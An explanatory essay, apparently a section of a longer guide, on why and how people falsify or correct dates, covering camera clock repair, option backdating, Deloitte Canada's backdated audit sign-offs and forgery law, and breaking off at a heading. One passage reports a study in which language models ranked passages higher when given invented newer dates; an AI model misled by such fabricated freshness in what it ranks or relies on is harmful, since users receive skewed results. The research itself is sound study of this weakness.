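People who forge an earlier date usually want to appear to have acted first, on time, or before they learned something inconvenient. An inventor may want her notes to appear to predate a rival's. The English solicitor wanted his colleague to think he had answered emails promptly. The suspect in the German forensics exercise needed his download to appear to predate the email that told him the material was illegal.

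Moving a timestamp either earlier or later can achieve that last aim. Half the students moved the download's timestamp earlier and half moved the email's later, so an assistant that treated only backward shifts as suspicious would have missed half the forgeries.

Some forgers want a later date to save a file from deletion. Large computing centres give researchers temporary storage, often called scratch space, and delete files that nobody has used recently. Falsifying a file's access date, which records when someone last read it, can make the file look recently used. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Scratch File System Purge Policy* allows deletion after ten days without use and prohibits changing access times to avoid it. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Scratch Filesystem Storage* sets a 60-day limit and warns that users who adjust access dates may have their accounts suspended. Lawrence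 Livermore National Laboratory has the same limit and contacts the manager of anyone it catches. Purdue University's *Scratch File Purging* only discourages refreshing files in bulk "without genuine use", but people who do it may lose access.

Administrators evidently expect people to try this, though none of these policies gives a figure for how many do. The University of Alberta says its staff can detect the practice and will ask users to move the files elsewhere. It also says it ignores last-modified dates when deciding what to delete, because ordinary programming tools such as Git and Make can set them far in the past. A file may therefore get an early date without anyone intending to deceive.

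At TACC, reading a file updates its access time on the machines that run calculations but not on the login computers. A researcher who read a file on a login computer yesterday could ask for its access time to be set to yesterday. That date would be accurate, but she would still break the rule if she asked in order to avoid deletion.

Publishers move dates forward to make old material look fresh. Google (2019) told them they can give a substantially changed article a new date but should not "artificially freshen" a story without adding significant information. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Faking Article Dates Is An Old Trick* reported a complaint that the magazine *Fast Company* was putting the current date on an old article. The writer doubted that this helped, since Google knows when it first found a page. Lancheres (2026), in an audit for the search software company On-Page.ai,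 found that only the date had changed on seven of nine health pages marked as recently updated. The sample is very small, and the company has an interest in the subject.

A newer date can raise a passage's position when an AI system ranks search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven language models rank 100 passages for each of 129 searches, then rank them again with an invented publication date added to each passage. The lowest passage got a date in 2025, the next one up got 2024, and so on to 1926 at the top. All seven models moved newer-looking passages up, which made the average date in the top ten 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of searches. Ranking by date alone would have made it 90 years later, so the effect was mostly modest, though one passage moved 95 places. The models were all from 2024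 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Lancheres found no statistically significant preference for fresh pages in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

A "last updated" date can mislead without being false. Fang and colleagues note that most web updates are minor, such as correcting a typo, but still reset the date. Someone did update the page that day, so this isn't fabrication as defined here, although a reader looking for current medical advice may be no better off. Changing the original publication date to today would be fabrication, because nobody wrote the article today.

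A rule about how recently something happened gives people another reason to forge a later date. A bank, for example, may accept only a utility bill from the last three months. The ambulance target was also a rule about recency, since the emergency call had to be less than eight minutes old when help arrived. *Hitting and missing targets* reports that a 2006 audit found inaccurate response times at six of 31 trusts, some of which had not started the clock as soon as the call came in. Starting it a minute late improves the result as much as recording the ambulance's arrival a minute early. Some of the inaccuracies may have been careless, since other trusts had failed to synchronise their clocks.

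### Compile dates in the EMBER2024 collection

In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) checked the compile timestamps of 2,884,868 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. The programs came from a collection of more than 3.2 million files that *EMBER2024* (2025) introduced for testing malware detectors. A compile timestamp is supposed to show when someone built a program from its source code. Raff and Kapoor compared it with an independent date, the day somebody first submitted the file to VirusTotal, an online service that scans suspicious files. The timestamp preceded the first submission by a median of 203.5 days for harmless programs and 3,157.3 days, or more than eight and a half years, for malicious ones.

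Raff and Kapoor warn that a date long before the first sighting may be true, so this evidence for distrusting early dates is weaker than it looks. Both work at the security company CrowdStrike, and they know of programs that existed for months or years without anyone submitting them to such a service. They also built a statistical model to separate true compile dates from false ones. It rated dates more than a year before the first sighting as almost certainly false, but they caution that its estimates of programs' ages depend on assuming that large gaps come from altered dates.

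A compile date *after* the first sighting must be false, since nobody can submit a program before it exists. Raff and Kapoor's figures for their training data, the larger part of their dataset, imply that about 12% of harmless programs and 6% of malicious ones had a compile date more than a day after the first sighting. The ratio of malicious to harmless is about 0.55, so an impossibly late date is mild evidence that a program is harmless. These figures compare malicious and harmless programs, not dishonest and honest requests, but they show that a date can be certainly false without suggesting bad intent. Some harmless software, such as reproducible builds, carries a value in the date field that nobody meant as a date.

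Compile dates before 1995 were more common in malicious programs. In the same training data, about 17% of malicious programs and 8% of harmless ones had such a date. In the later files kept aside for testing, the figures were 22% and 17%, so the ratio fell from about 2 to 1.3. Many of these dates were zero, which computers read as 1 January 1970. Malware authors sometimes wipe the field on purpose, as the makers of the spyware InvisiMole did. But the garbled dates in Misdat, another malicious program, were a side effect of the tool used to build it.

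## How the new date was chosen

The user with the contract asked for 28 March because the cutoff for a bonus was 31 March. If the company had set the cutoff at 5 April, the user would probably have asked for a date in early April. The Florida photographer's six-hour change came from the difference between two time zones, so no bonus or deadline could have affected it.

People arrive at a target date in three main ways. A *derived* date is based on evidence of when the event happened. A *conventional* date is set by a rule that is independent of that time by design. A *selected* date is chosen for the effect it will have if somebody believes it.

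| Target date | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | Six hours earlier, because Florida is six hours behind | Better evidence |
| Conventional | The release date, on every file in a public archive | A different rule |
| Selected | 28 March, to earn the bonus | A different deadline |

Repairs mostly use derived dates, normalisation uses conventional ones and fabrication uses selected ones. The reason for asking doesn't determine which kind of date it is. Someone who signed a contract on 28 March, and has an email to prove it, may want the date corrected only because a bonus depends on it. The date is still derived, because the email determines which date he asks for.

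### Why "exact" and "arbitrary" mislead

A date's appearance is a poor guide to where it came from. The husband who shifted the timestamps on his wife's Antarctic photographs by 15 hours and 5 minutes chose that oddly exact figure because her clock was wrong by that amount. A developer who dates a program by the last change to its source code also uses an exact value, often down to the second, but it isn't when the program was built. Putting 1 January 1980 on every file in an archive is arbitrary, but it deceives nobody who knows the convention.

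Fabricated dates and times can be exact or approximate. Someone inventing the time of a phone call might say 09:47 or "about ten". Exactness is useful only when the requester can show how they got the date or time, because someone else can then repeat the calculation.

### A clock in the picture

A *time anchor* is independent evidence of the true time that someone can use to check a clock or a timestamp. One of the simplest is a clock that appears in a photograph. In *Correcting the capture time of your photos*, a photographer who never sets the camera's clock describes photographing clocks on trips instead, usually on public transport. Back home, the photographer selects all the photos from the trip in the editing program Lightroom and enters the time shown on the clock for that one picture. The program then shifts the others by the same amount. The method also worked years later on a set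 from 2005, because one of the pictures had a clock in it.

Suppose a station clock shows 14:32 in a picture that the camera stamped 11:47. The correction takes three steps:

1. Read the true time from the station clock, 14:32.
2. Subtract the stamped time: 14:32 − 11:47 = 2 hours 45 minutes.
3. Add that difference to every picture the camera took while its clock had the same error. A picture stamped 11:20 becomes 14:05.

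If the subtraction gives a negative number, the camera was fast and the same steps move the pictures earlier.

There are a few ways to get this wrong. A clock with hands looks the same at 2:32 in the morning and 2:32 in the afternoon, and it doesn't show the date. The station clock may itself be slow, or may have stopped. One clock also gives the camera's error at only one moment, which isn't enough if the camera drifts. With two clocks, and assuming a steady drift, the correction for a picture taken at time t is

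S(t) = S₁ + (S₂ − S₁) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where S₁ and S₂ are the differences at the two clocks and t₁ and t₂ are the times of those pictures. If the camera was 2 hours 45 minutes slow on the first day and 2 hours 55 minutes slow ten days later, a picture from halfway through needs 2 hours 50 minutes.

A second clock is also a good test of whether the requester worked out the offset or made it up. Suppose a man says his camera was 2 hours 45 minutes slow, and another of his pictures shows a digital departure board. If he is right, the corrected time of that picture should match the time on the board to within a few minutes. If he made the figure up, and we treat every offset in a 24-hour day as equally likely, the chance of a match to within five minutes either way is 10 minutes in 1,440, or 1 in 144. A match would therefore be strong evidence of an honest repair, but weaker if he had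 first removed any pictures that didn't fit his figure.

### Satellite time

Positioning satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time. A camera or phone with a satellite receiver can save that time in the photograph, in separate date fields from the capture time set by the device's clock. The satellite time can then be used to check the device's clock. The Flickr comparison of camera timestamps relied on this check.

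Satellite fields use UTC, the reference time from which the world's time zones are counted, while the capture time is normally local. Suppose the woman who flew from London to Denver had a receiver in her camera, and her breakfast picture has a capture time of 15:10 and a satellite time of 14:10 UTC. Her camera seems to be an hour fast. But Denver is six hours behind UTC in June, so the true local time was 08:10 and the camera was seven hours fast. Correcting by one hour would leave the capture time six hours late. A receiver that has lost its signal can also leave an old reading in the field, so comparing several pictures is worthwhile.

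### Anchors on computers and phones

Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024), in *Was the clock correct?*, apply the same subtraction to computers. They define a time anchor as a digital trace associated with both a time from the device's own clock, T_S, and a matching time from a reliable outside source, T_E. The clock's error is then

S = T_E − T_S

Web browsing leaves many such traces, because the address of a page sometimes includes the time according to the website's server. To test this, the team made two identical copies of a Windows computer. They left one clock alone and set the other back from 16:04 to 13:09, a change of 2 hours 55 minutes, then ran the same Google search on both. On the altered copy, the browser's history recorded the search at 13:10:52, but the page's address contained the time 16:05:55, which is 2 hours, 55 minutes and 3 seconds later. On the untouched copy,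 the two times were 21 seconds apart.

The same experiment produced a misleading anchor. When the team reloaded the search page on the untouched computer at 11:36, the page's address still contained the time of the original search, 10:44:59. Anyone who compared the two times would have concluded that the computer's correct clock was 51 minutes fast.

Vanini and colleagues therefore treat a single anchor as weak evidence and want several independent ones that agree. An anchor is also direct evidence only about its own moment. If somebody set the clock back five hours between two anchors, a file from that interval dated 10:02 may really come from 15:02. For events that leave no anchor, the examiner has to look for signs of a clock change, such as numbered log entries whose times run backwards.

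The appendix describes the murder trial of Richard Dabate, who said that an intruder had shot his wife at about 9:05 a.m. Her Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker, recorded movement until 10:05. The defence argued that the tracker took its time from another device, whose clock might have been wrong. Her iPhone had also recorded activity on Facebook at about 9:40, which couldn't confirm the Fitbit's last reading but also contradicted Dabate's account. The jury convicted him in 2022.

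The time used to correct a timestamp has to come from a different clock. Jang, Lee and colleagues tested four Samsung phones with the clock correct, set back and set forward. Call logs, voice recordings and web browsing records mostly followed the phone's clock, while some text messages, notes, emails and cloud files kept a time from outside the phone. Someone who wants to correct the date of a voice recording therefore learns little from the phone's call log, since a faulty clock would have made both wrong by the same amount, but an email might show the right date.

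Some anchors give only a limit. In *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026), examiners finished copying the memory card from a HackRF One, a small radio device, at 08:42:28 UTC, but the device had dated its last change to the card 09:33:42. That change must have happened before the copy was finished, so the device's clock was at least 51 minutes ahead of UTC. Local time in Türkiye, which is three hours ahead of UTC, fits that limit, but so do many other settings.

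All this evidence is about clocks, and Vanini and colleagues explicitly excluded timestamps that someone edits after the computer writes them. An anchor can support the claim that a camera's clock was slow, which many repairs depend on, but it can't establish when two people signed a contract unless it recorded something about the signing.

### Judging the time from the picture itself

Shadows, snow or bare trees in a photograph can indicate when it was taken. In *Content-Aware Detection of Temporal Metadata Manipulation*, Padilha, Salem and colleagues (2021) built a system to check whether an outdoor picture matched its claimed month and hour. The system used the picture, the claimed time, the location and a satellite image of the area to estimate the probability of a mismatch. The team trained it on about 280,000 pictures from webcams and smartphones. They tested it on 25,000 pictures,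 pairing each once with its true timestamp and once with the timestamp of another picture chosen at random.

The system classified 81.1% correctly, compared with 59.0% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. But the training and test pictures shared some cameras. When Padilha and colleagues tested a version on pictures from cameras that were not in its training data, accuracy fell to 67.9%. If that version was equally accurate on true and false timestamps, a verdict of "false" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.679 / 0.321, or about 2.1.

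The size of the change also mattered. The original version detected more than 75% of changes that moved a picture by at least three months or six hours, but fewer than 20% of those that moved it by a single hour or month. It might therefore have flagged the picture of the Florida deer in daylight at 10 PM, but it would have been little help with a missed change to summer time or a picture moved from 9 April to 28 March.

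Researchers have since tried to estimate the time directly, without knowing the location. *What Time Tells Us?* (2025) does this for the time of day. *GT-Loc* (Shatwell, Dave and colleagues, 2025) estimates the month, the hour and the place from the image alone. On cameras new to the system, its average errors were 1.40 months and 2.72 hours. Shatwell and colleagues reran the 2021 method, which had average errors of 1.62 months and 3.61 hours even with the location supplied. A uniformly random guess would be off by three months and six hours on average, so the newer system has learned a good deal about light and seasons. It still can't confirm a day or an hour, and it doesn't estimate the year.

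A family with a box of old prints often needs to know the year. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a review, describes an earlier system that dated pictures from 1930 to 1999 with an average error of just under eight years. The review also warns that dating a picture by its content works only if the scene contains clues to its date. A picture of a plain wall, for example, may contain none.

General-purpose AI models can use written and cultural clues to date photographs. In *GTPred*, Li, Chen and Wang (2026) asked 15 of them for the year and place of 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years. Signs referring to a member of the Beatles helped to date one photograph of a rally to 1966. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.88 out of 1 for the year, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, and the best openly available model scored 0.59. The answers came from a website that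 explains the solutions to a daily guessing game, so they may have been in some models' training data. The models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

These systems are most useful for catching a date that can't be right. If a user wants to date a picture to 1974 but it shows a smartphone, the date is false, whatever the reason for the request. The systems are less useful for confirming a date, because a picture that looks right for 1974 could just as easily come from 1973.

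### Dates set by convention

In reproducible builds, developers usually check that their copies of a program match by comparing short fingerprints calculated from every byte of the file. Changing even one byte changes the fingerprint.

Suppose Anna builds a program on 5 October and Ben builds it on 6 October, and their fingerprints don't match. If each file contains the day of its build, the mismatch could come from the date or from malicious code added to Anna's copy, and they can't tell which from the fingerprints. If both files contain the agreed date, 12 March, and the fingerprints still differ, something other than the date is responsible, and Anna and Ben have a reason to investigate. Many build tools can read the agreed date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of from the computer's clock.

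A false date makes tampering easier to find. Choosing the date by a rule works because anyone can look up the rule and get the same answer. Anna doesn't have to trust Ben's memory or motives, and neither of them gains anything from 12 March rather than 13 March. A selected date can't be checked this way, because a stranger who knew nothing about the bonus couldn't arrive at 28 March.

Conventional dates can still mislead people who don't know the rule. If the HackRF device has no working backup battery, its clock loses the date whenever the power goes off, so its software moves a stored date forward one day each time the device starts. Someone who switches it on three times in one afternoon will have files dated on three different days. The dates preserve the order of the sessions but don't show when any of them happened. If the owner asks an assistant to replace those dates with the real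 one, the request is a repair, even though the convention was working as intended.

### Executive stock options

The best-known statistical evidence about selected dates comes from executive pay. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Companies usually set that price at the market price on the day they grant the option, which makes the grant "at-the-money". Suppose a board grants options on 100,000 shares when the price is $30, but dates the grant three weeks earlier, when the price was $20. The executive can then buy shares worth $30 for $20 each, a gain of $1 million from the date alone.

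Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how often this happened. Their sample was 39,888 grants to chief executives, presidents and board chairmen at 7,774 American companies, dated from 1996 to 2005. A company that makes grants at the same time every year has little opportunity to choose a better date, so they concentrated on 20,322 unscheduled grants that were at-the-money.

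For each grant, they compared the share's return in the 20 trading days after the date with its return in the 20 trading days up to it. If nobody chooses the date with hindsight, the later return should be worse about half the time. If somebody picks a day when the price was at a low point, the price will have fallen before it and risen afterwards, so the later return should be better. Let p be the fraction of grants that someone manipulated and q the fraction with the worse return afterwards. Only honest grants contribute to q, and only half of them do:

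q = 0.5 × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 2q

This gave an estimate that 18.9% of the unscheduled at-the-money grants were manipulated, which corresponds to a q of about 40.6%. The estimate for the whole sample was 13.6%.

The method can't distinguish backdating from other ways of timing a grant, such as making it just before good news. Heron and Lie tested how much this matters using grants that companies reported within a day, which left almost no time to backdate. The method's estimate for these grants was 0.3%, so other explanations probably account for little of the total. When they replaced the real grant dates with random ones at the same companies, the return after the date was higher than the return before it 48% of the time, close to the 50% the method assumes.

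From 29 August 2002, American regulators required executives to report a grant within two business days. The estimate for unscheduled at-the-money grants fell from 23.0% before the rule to 10.0% afterwards. Under the rule, it was 7.0% for grants reported on time and 19.9% for those reported late. The filing date works rather like a time anchor because it comes from outside the company. A company that files within two days can choose from only two days of past prices, while one that files a month late has a month to choose from. Some companies may also have filed late because they had backdated.

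A date chosen by a fixed rule isn't necessarily conventional. Heron and Lie cite press reports of a lawsuit in which Micrel alleged that its former auditor had approved a formula for pricing employees' options. The formula would set the option price at the stock's lowest price in the 30 days after the company approved the grant. Anyone applying it would get the same date, but that date would still be chosen for its effect on the price.

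### Why the pattern doesn't convict a single grant

If the estimate of 18.9% is right, 189 of every 1,000 unscheduled at-the-money grants were manipulated. Under the method's assumptions, all 189 show a better return after the grant date than before it, and so do half of the other 811, or about 406. Only 189 of the 595 grants that show the pattern, or 32%, were manipulated. Accusing every executive whose grant shows the pattern would therefore be wrong about two times in three.

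Honest grants show the pattern half as often as manipulated ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, which is weak evidence about any one grant. The overall estimate can still be fairly precise, because across 20,000 grants the random rises and falls largely cancel out and a lasting excess remains. For grants reported on time, where the estimate was 7.0%, a likelihood ratio of 2 gives a 13% chance that a grant showing the pattern is manipulated.

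Evidence about a particular grant has to come from another source, usually the company's own records. TurboChef Technologies, for example, disclosed in its annual report for 2006 evidence that former managers and directors had chosen some grant dates in hindsight. Some of the repriced grants used the lowest closing price within a range of dates.

### Why honest requests gather around important dates

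An assistant that knows which dates would benefit a requester might expect to do better than this. Suppose only five days in the year would serve a fabricator's purpose, and fabricators always choose one of them. If honest target dates fall evenly over 365 days, the likelihood ratio for choosing a useful day is

1 / (5 / 365) = 73

If one request in ten is fabrication, a ratio of 73 raises the probability to 89%, which looks close to proof.

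The weak point is the assumption that honest dates fall evenly. As with essay deadlines, people mostly notice wrong dates when the date matters. A taxpayer preparing a return finds that a receipt has last year's date, and a photographer discovers a wrong capture time when a competition accepts only pictures from that year. The same errors on a lunch receipt or a casual photo may go unnoticed. Honest requests are therefore a biased sample of honest errors. If 20% of them also ask for one of the five useful days, the ratio drops to 1 / 0.20 = 5.

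| Honest requests that land on the five days | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fabrication, if one request in ten is fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% (evenly spread) | 73 | 89% |
| 5% | 20 | 69% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |

Both the 20% and the assumption that fabricators always pick one of the five days are invented. If only 60% of them do, the ratio falls from 5 to 3. An assistant would need the honest share for its own users, which could be very different for an accountant's office and a family photo service. Heron and Lie had an easier problem because companies were supposed to report every grant, whether or not anyone questioned its date, while an assistant sees only the dates that somebody wanted to change.

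Often more than five days would work. If the contract bonus covers everything signed between 1 January and 31 March, any of 90 days would earn it. The ratio then can't exceed 365 / 90, or about 4, even if honest dates are evenly spread over the year, so the choice of 28 March reveals very little. An email from the other party returning the signed contract on 28 March would reveal much more, because the mail server would have recorded the same date whether or not there was a bonus.

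## Dating a record to when the work was done

Suppose an email proves that the parties to the contract agreed on all its terms on 28 March, but they signed it on 9 April. The user asks the assistant to put 28 March beside the signatures. He has chosen a day when something relevant happened, unlike an executive who picks a grant date from a list of past share prices. But a reader who sees 28 March beside a signature will wrongly think the contract was signed that day.

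The hardest requests to classify come from people who are making or finishing a record now and want it to have the date of an earlier event that did occur. A manager who types up minutes in June for a May meeting may want them dated May. A builder who inspected a roof last week and fills in the form today may want last week's date on it.

### The sign-offs at Deloitte Canada

An auditor checks a company's accounts and issues a report that investors rely on. A file of working papers supports the report, and each paper records one check, such as a count of the client's stock. The person who did the check and a reviewer both sign off the paper, and each sign-off has a date.

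Between November 2016 and May 2018, auditors at Deloitte in Canada changed the clocks on their computers so that the audit software would put false dates, mostly earlier ones, on their sign-offs. CPA Ontario, the province's accounting regulator, investigated. According to its *Settlement Agreement* with Deloitte, at least 35 auditors did this, in over 930 working papers from 39 audits. These figures cover only Ontario.

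Until 7 November 2016, the software let auditors choose the sign-off date, so nobody needed to change a computer's clock to alter it. The firm's guidance was to use the day they actually signed. The global Deloitte network then removed the choice, and the software began taking the date from the computer. Staff in the Canadian firm's national office realised that auditors could get round this by changing the clock. They considered telling everyone not to, but decided that a warning might "socialize" the trick, meaning teach it to people who hadn't thought of it.

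On a compulsory call, the firm told its audit partners that backdating working papers was no longer allowed. But much of the call concerned auditors elsewhere who had altered papers around the time of an inspection, and some partners thought the ban covered only archived files. The next version of the firm's audit guide also left out the instruction to use the actual sign-off date. This left real room for confusion, but early in 2017 two partners told their own teams that changing the clock was unacceptable. Neither raised the issue with the firm's leaders, and several other partners were changing the clock themselves.

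In more than half of the identified cases, auditors made the change after the firm had issued its audit report and moved the sign-off to a date before the report. Auditors are supposed to finish gathering and reviewing their evidence before they give an opinion, so a paper signed a week after the report makes a reader wonder whether the firm gave its opinion first and did the checking later. The remaining changes moved a sign-off between two dates before the report or between two dates after it.

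CPA Ontario found that most of the chosen dates were of three kinds:

| Date the auditor chose | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| On or before the date of the audit report | The report |
| When the auditor thought the work would have been finished | Memory or an estimate |
| A date consistent with a colleague's sign-off | The colleague's date |

An auditor who tried to remember when the work ended was at least trying to date the work. Someone can match a sign-off to the report's date or a colleague's date without knowing when the work was done.

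According to the *Order* (2021) of the Canadian Public Accountability Board, the national audit regulator, the matching often came about after someone on the audit team ran a program to find missing sign-offs and impossible sequences, such as a preparer signing after the reviewer. That person then told colleagues, including partners, to add the missing sign-offs with earlier dates. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied the board's allegations.

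Suppose Priya reviews a working paper on 8 March, and Tom, who prepared it, notices on 20 March that he never signed it. If he signs with the true date, 20 March, the program will warn that the preparer signed after the reviewer. Any date up to 8 March will clear the warning. Tom may have finished on 6 March and may enter that date, but the program would also accept 1 March or 8 March, so he can clear the warning without checking when he finished.

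### "The right thing but in the wrong way"

In February 2018 an audit partner reported the practice at an office in another province. The firm stopped it within weeks by removing people's permission to change their computers' clocks, although at least one partner managed to carry on until May. It then hired outside lawyers, whose investigation took more than a year and covered about 100 interviews and 83,000 emails.

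The auditors told the lawyers that they had changed the dates to show more accurately when they had done the work. Deloitte believed them. It disciplined 12 partners and 12 employees for breaking its own policy, but concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". It told CPA Ontario that the backdating had not compromised any audit or broken the profession's rules.

CPA Ontario's investigators then found that in many cases the chosen dates were not when the auditors had finished the work. The agreement doesn't give a number, but the finding still damages the defence, because an auditor who meant to record the true date and entered a different one was at best guessing. The auditors had also given the lawyers less flattering reasons. They wanted to avoid the inconvenience of writing a note to explain a late sign-off, and they said nobody had given them clear direction.

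Deloitte's investigation had limited means of testing what the auditors said. The computer logs that recorded clock changes went back six months at most. Deloitte took the short duration of these changes as a sign that nobody had done substantial work with the clock set back, but some lasted up to two hours, which is long enough for substantial work. Even a short change doesn't show that the work was done on time because, as CPA Ontario pointed out, an auditor could work for hours with the clock right and then turn it back just long enough to sign. An auditor who had finished on time and forgotten to sign would leave the same brief entry in the log, so the entry's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

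Most of the cases came to light through emails, which can only reveal people who wrote about what they were doing. Deloitte had named 25 accountants and students, and CPA Ontario's investigators raised the number to 35. Deloitte's reviewers had not rated how much the paper mattered to its audit in 731 of the 930 cases. Nobody told the lead partners on seven of the 39 audits, although they knew those audits best and could have helped judge the damage. The firm treated the matter as an audit quality issue and didn't involve its ethics specialists until the disciplinary stage. CPA Ontario thought this narrow focus risked confirmation bias, and that the firm should have been more sceptical when auditors said they hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

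As a result, nobody can now say how many of the 930 papers had late signatures and how many had late work, but this does not establish that the auditors were lying. Deloitte admitted failures in its policies, training and investigation, and CPA Ontario (2023) announced that the firm would pay a $900,000 fine and $695,000 in costs.

Compliance Week's *Hay & Watson loses PCAOB registration over altered audit docs* describes another Canadian case, in which the owner of a small Vancouver firm had staff alter, add to and backdate working papers months after the deadline for completing the file. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, permanently revoked the firm's registration, partly for failing to cooperate with an inspection. Someone who rewrites a paper and gives the new version an old date can't argue, as Tom could, that the paper was finished and only the signature was late, because the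 new content didn't exist on that date.

### The dated note

The Deloitte auditors could argue that the Canadian standard on audit documentation supports them, because it requires auditors to record who performed the work and "the date such work was completed". But auditors must also accurately record the day they sign. If Tom finished on 6 March and signed on 20 March, a single date field can't meet both requirements.

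The solution is to give both dates. An auditor who signs late is expected to record the actual date of the sign-off and add a note to the file saying when the work was completed. Tom's might read: "Signed 20 March. Work completed 6 March; I forgot to sign at the time." Deloitte's guide called for such a note both before and after the software changed. A record that carries its true date and states the date of the earlier event in words can be called a *dated note*.

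A note helps the reader partly because the two dates come from different sources. The 20 March date comes from the clock, while 6 March is Tom's own claim and may be wrong. A reader can look for an email or draft from early March and, if there is none, ask what happened in the two weeks between. If Tom silently backdates the sign-off, the reader doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

The date of writing is also useful. The auditing standard warns that documentation prepared after the work is likely to be less accurate than that prepared at the time. Minutes typed from memory in June deserve less trust than minutes typed during the meeting in May, and a May date on the June version would hide that it was written later from memory. Amundsen Davis gives similar advice to people who expect to end up in court over something they never wrote down. They may make notes later to help their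 memory, but they shouldn't present them as notes made at the time.

Late entries in medical records follow the same convention. A nurse who gives a dose on Monday night but forgets to record it until Tuesday dates the entry Tuesday, marks it as late and states that she gave the dose on Monday. Suppose another nurse checked the chart early on Tuesday, before she added her entry, and gave a second dose because he saw no record of the first. If she dated her entry Monday, it would still describe the first dose accurately, but it would make him look careless by implying that the entry was there when he checked.

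A dated note doesn't prevent lying, since Tom could write a false completion date in it. But an honest person only has to add a sentence, while the note doesn't help someone who needs readers to believe the signature was made on 6 March. Tom's reaction to the idea is therefore some evidence of his purpose, though not very strong, because people who merely dislike paperwork would object too. Several of the Deloitte auditors said they backdated because writing the note was a nuisance.

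### Contracts "as of" an earlier date

Contracts conventionally use "as of" to refer to an earlier event. Adams Drafting's *Some Kinds of Backdating May Be Permissible* quotes an example from the Wisconsin state bar. If two parties clearly reach an agreement on 31 December 2009 but don't sign the contract until 3 January 2010, they may date it "as of" 31 December because that date accurately records when they agreed. The rest of the headline is a caution that permissible backdating isn't necessarily a good idea.

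An experienced reader will understand from "as of" that the signing may have happened on some other day, but not which day, and an inexperienced reader may miss the hint altogether. Farrell Fritz uses about 30 days as a rule of thumb for the longest gap an "as of" date can cover on its own. That figure is one lawyer's preference, but the reasoning behind it applies more widely, because the longer the gap, the more a reader who overlooks it will get wrong.

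Parker McCay's *Backdating Contracts* accepts an earlier date if it accurately records when the parties reached an unwritten agreement. It advises against using one if they believe the date is right but aren't sure. Two business partners who honestly remember shaking hands around Christmas would do better to write "around Christmas" in the contract than to choose 31 December.

The same phrase can also hide the fact that there was no earlier event. Perkins Coie describes a contract "effective as of December 31, 2012" between parties who didn't reach agreement until January 2013. They used the earlier date to get the previous year's much lower tax rate on capital gains. A buyer and seller can agree that the buyer takes the profits from 31 December, and that date is then correct for that purpose. But they can't agree to have made a 2013 deal in 2012, and the tax authority, which relies on the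 date, had no part in their agreement. The date an auditor finished work is also a fact, so Tom and Priya can't make it 6 March by agreeing on it.

### False dates in the criminal law

English law treats whether a date is false as a separate question from why someone wrote it. Under section 9(1)(g) of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, a document is false if it purports to have been made or altered on a date when it was not. The Act covers formal and informal documents, including information stored electronically.

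Oxford University Press' *Forgery*, a textbook chapter, explains that a forged document must not only contain something untrue but also "tell a lie about itself". A job applicant who invents a qualification in her letter has lied, but the letter is still from her, as it appears to be. If she writes a reference and signs it as her employer, the reference is false in the Act's sense. The chapter applies the same test to a document's own date. A deed that purports to have been executed on the 1st of the month, when the parties executed it on the 10th, is false even if the person who misdated it did so on his own deed.

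A deed signed on the 10th but dated the 1st misstates when the parties executed it, even if they agreed every term on the 1st. A deed that gives the 10th as the day of signing and the 1st as the day it takes effect makes no false claim about its date. Disclosing both dates can therefore remove the falsehood.

A conviction under section 1 of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* requires more than a false date. The defendant must also have intended somebody to accept the document as genuine and, because of that, to do or not do something to their own or another person's prejudice. Prosecutors have to prove both parts. The textbook cites a case in which an appeal court quashed a conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained the need to prove intended prejudice. The maximum sentence is ten years.

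"Prejudice" usually means losing money or the chance to make it, but section 10 also includes what a person does as a result of accepting a false document while performing a duty. An inspector who approves a file because of a false date might fall under this even if nobody loses money. But anything the deceived person already had an enforceable duty to do doesn't count as prejudice. Suppose a company owes a bonus on every deal agreed by 31 March, whenever the parties sign, and an employee backdates a signature to avoid an argument about a deal he did agree on 28 March. The signature date is false, but on the wording of the Act the payment may not count as prejudice, because the company owed it anyway.

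Older cases show what people have tried to gain from a false date. In 1896 a court treated a telegram as a forgery after somebody had antedated it to defraud a bookmaker. In 1939 a man was guilty of forgery after he changed the date on a financial settlement to one before a new Act of Parliament to avoid tax. Under the present law, the prosecution wouldn't have to show that his new date was early enough to avoid the tax.

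What counts as forgery is less clear when a machine writes the record. A coach driver interfered with his tachograph, the device that records driving hours, so that it showed a break he hadn't taken. The court held that the record was a forgery but indicated that a handwritten statement of the same lie would not have been. The textbook describes this distinction as baffling. Changing a computer's clock so that the software writes a false date looks more like the driver's method than like an ordinary written lie. The comparison with the Deloitte case is limited, though, because those proceedings were disciplinary and took place under Canadian rules.

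The relevant federal offence in the United States is in section 1519 of the criminal code (*Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2011 edition). It applies to anyone who knowingly falsifies a record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have begun, since the section also covers acts "in contemplation of" one.

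People often have more than one reason for changing a date. The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, requires a substantial intent to obstruct, but it needn't be the only intent or even the main one. An engineer might put last month's date on the record of a safety check partly because he remembers doing the check then and partly to stop a federal inspector from asking why he wrote it up late. If he knows that the record misstates when he made it, wanting to get the date of the check right isn't a complete defence.

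### When the requester sincerely believes the date

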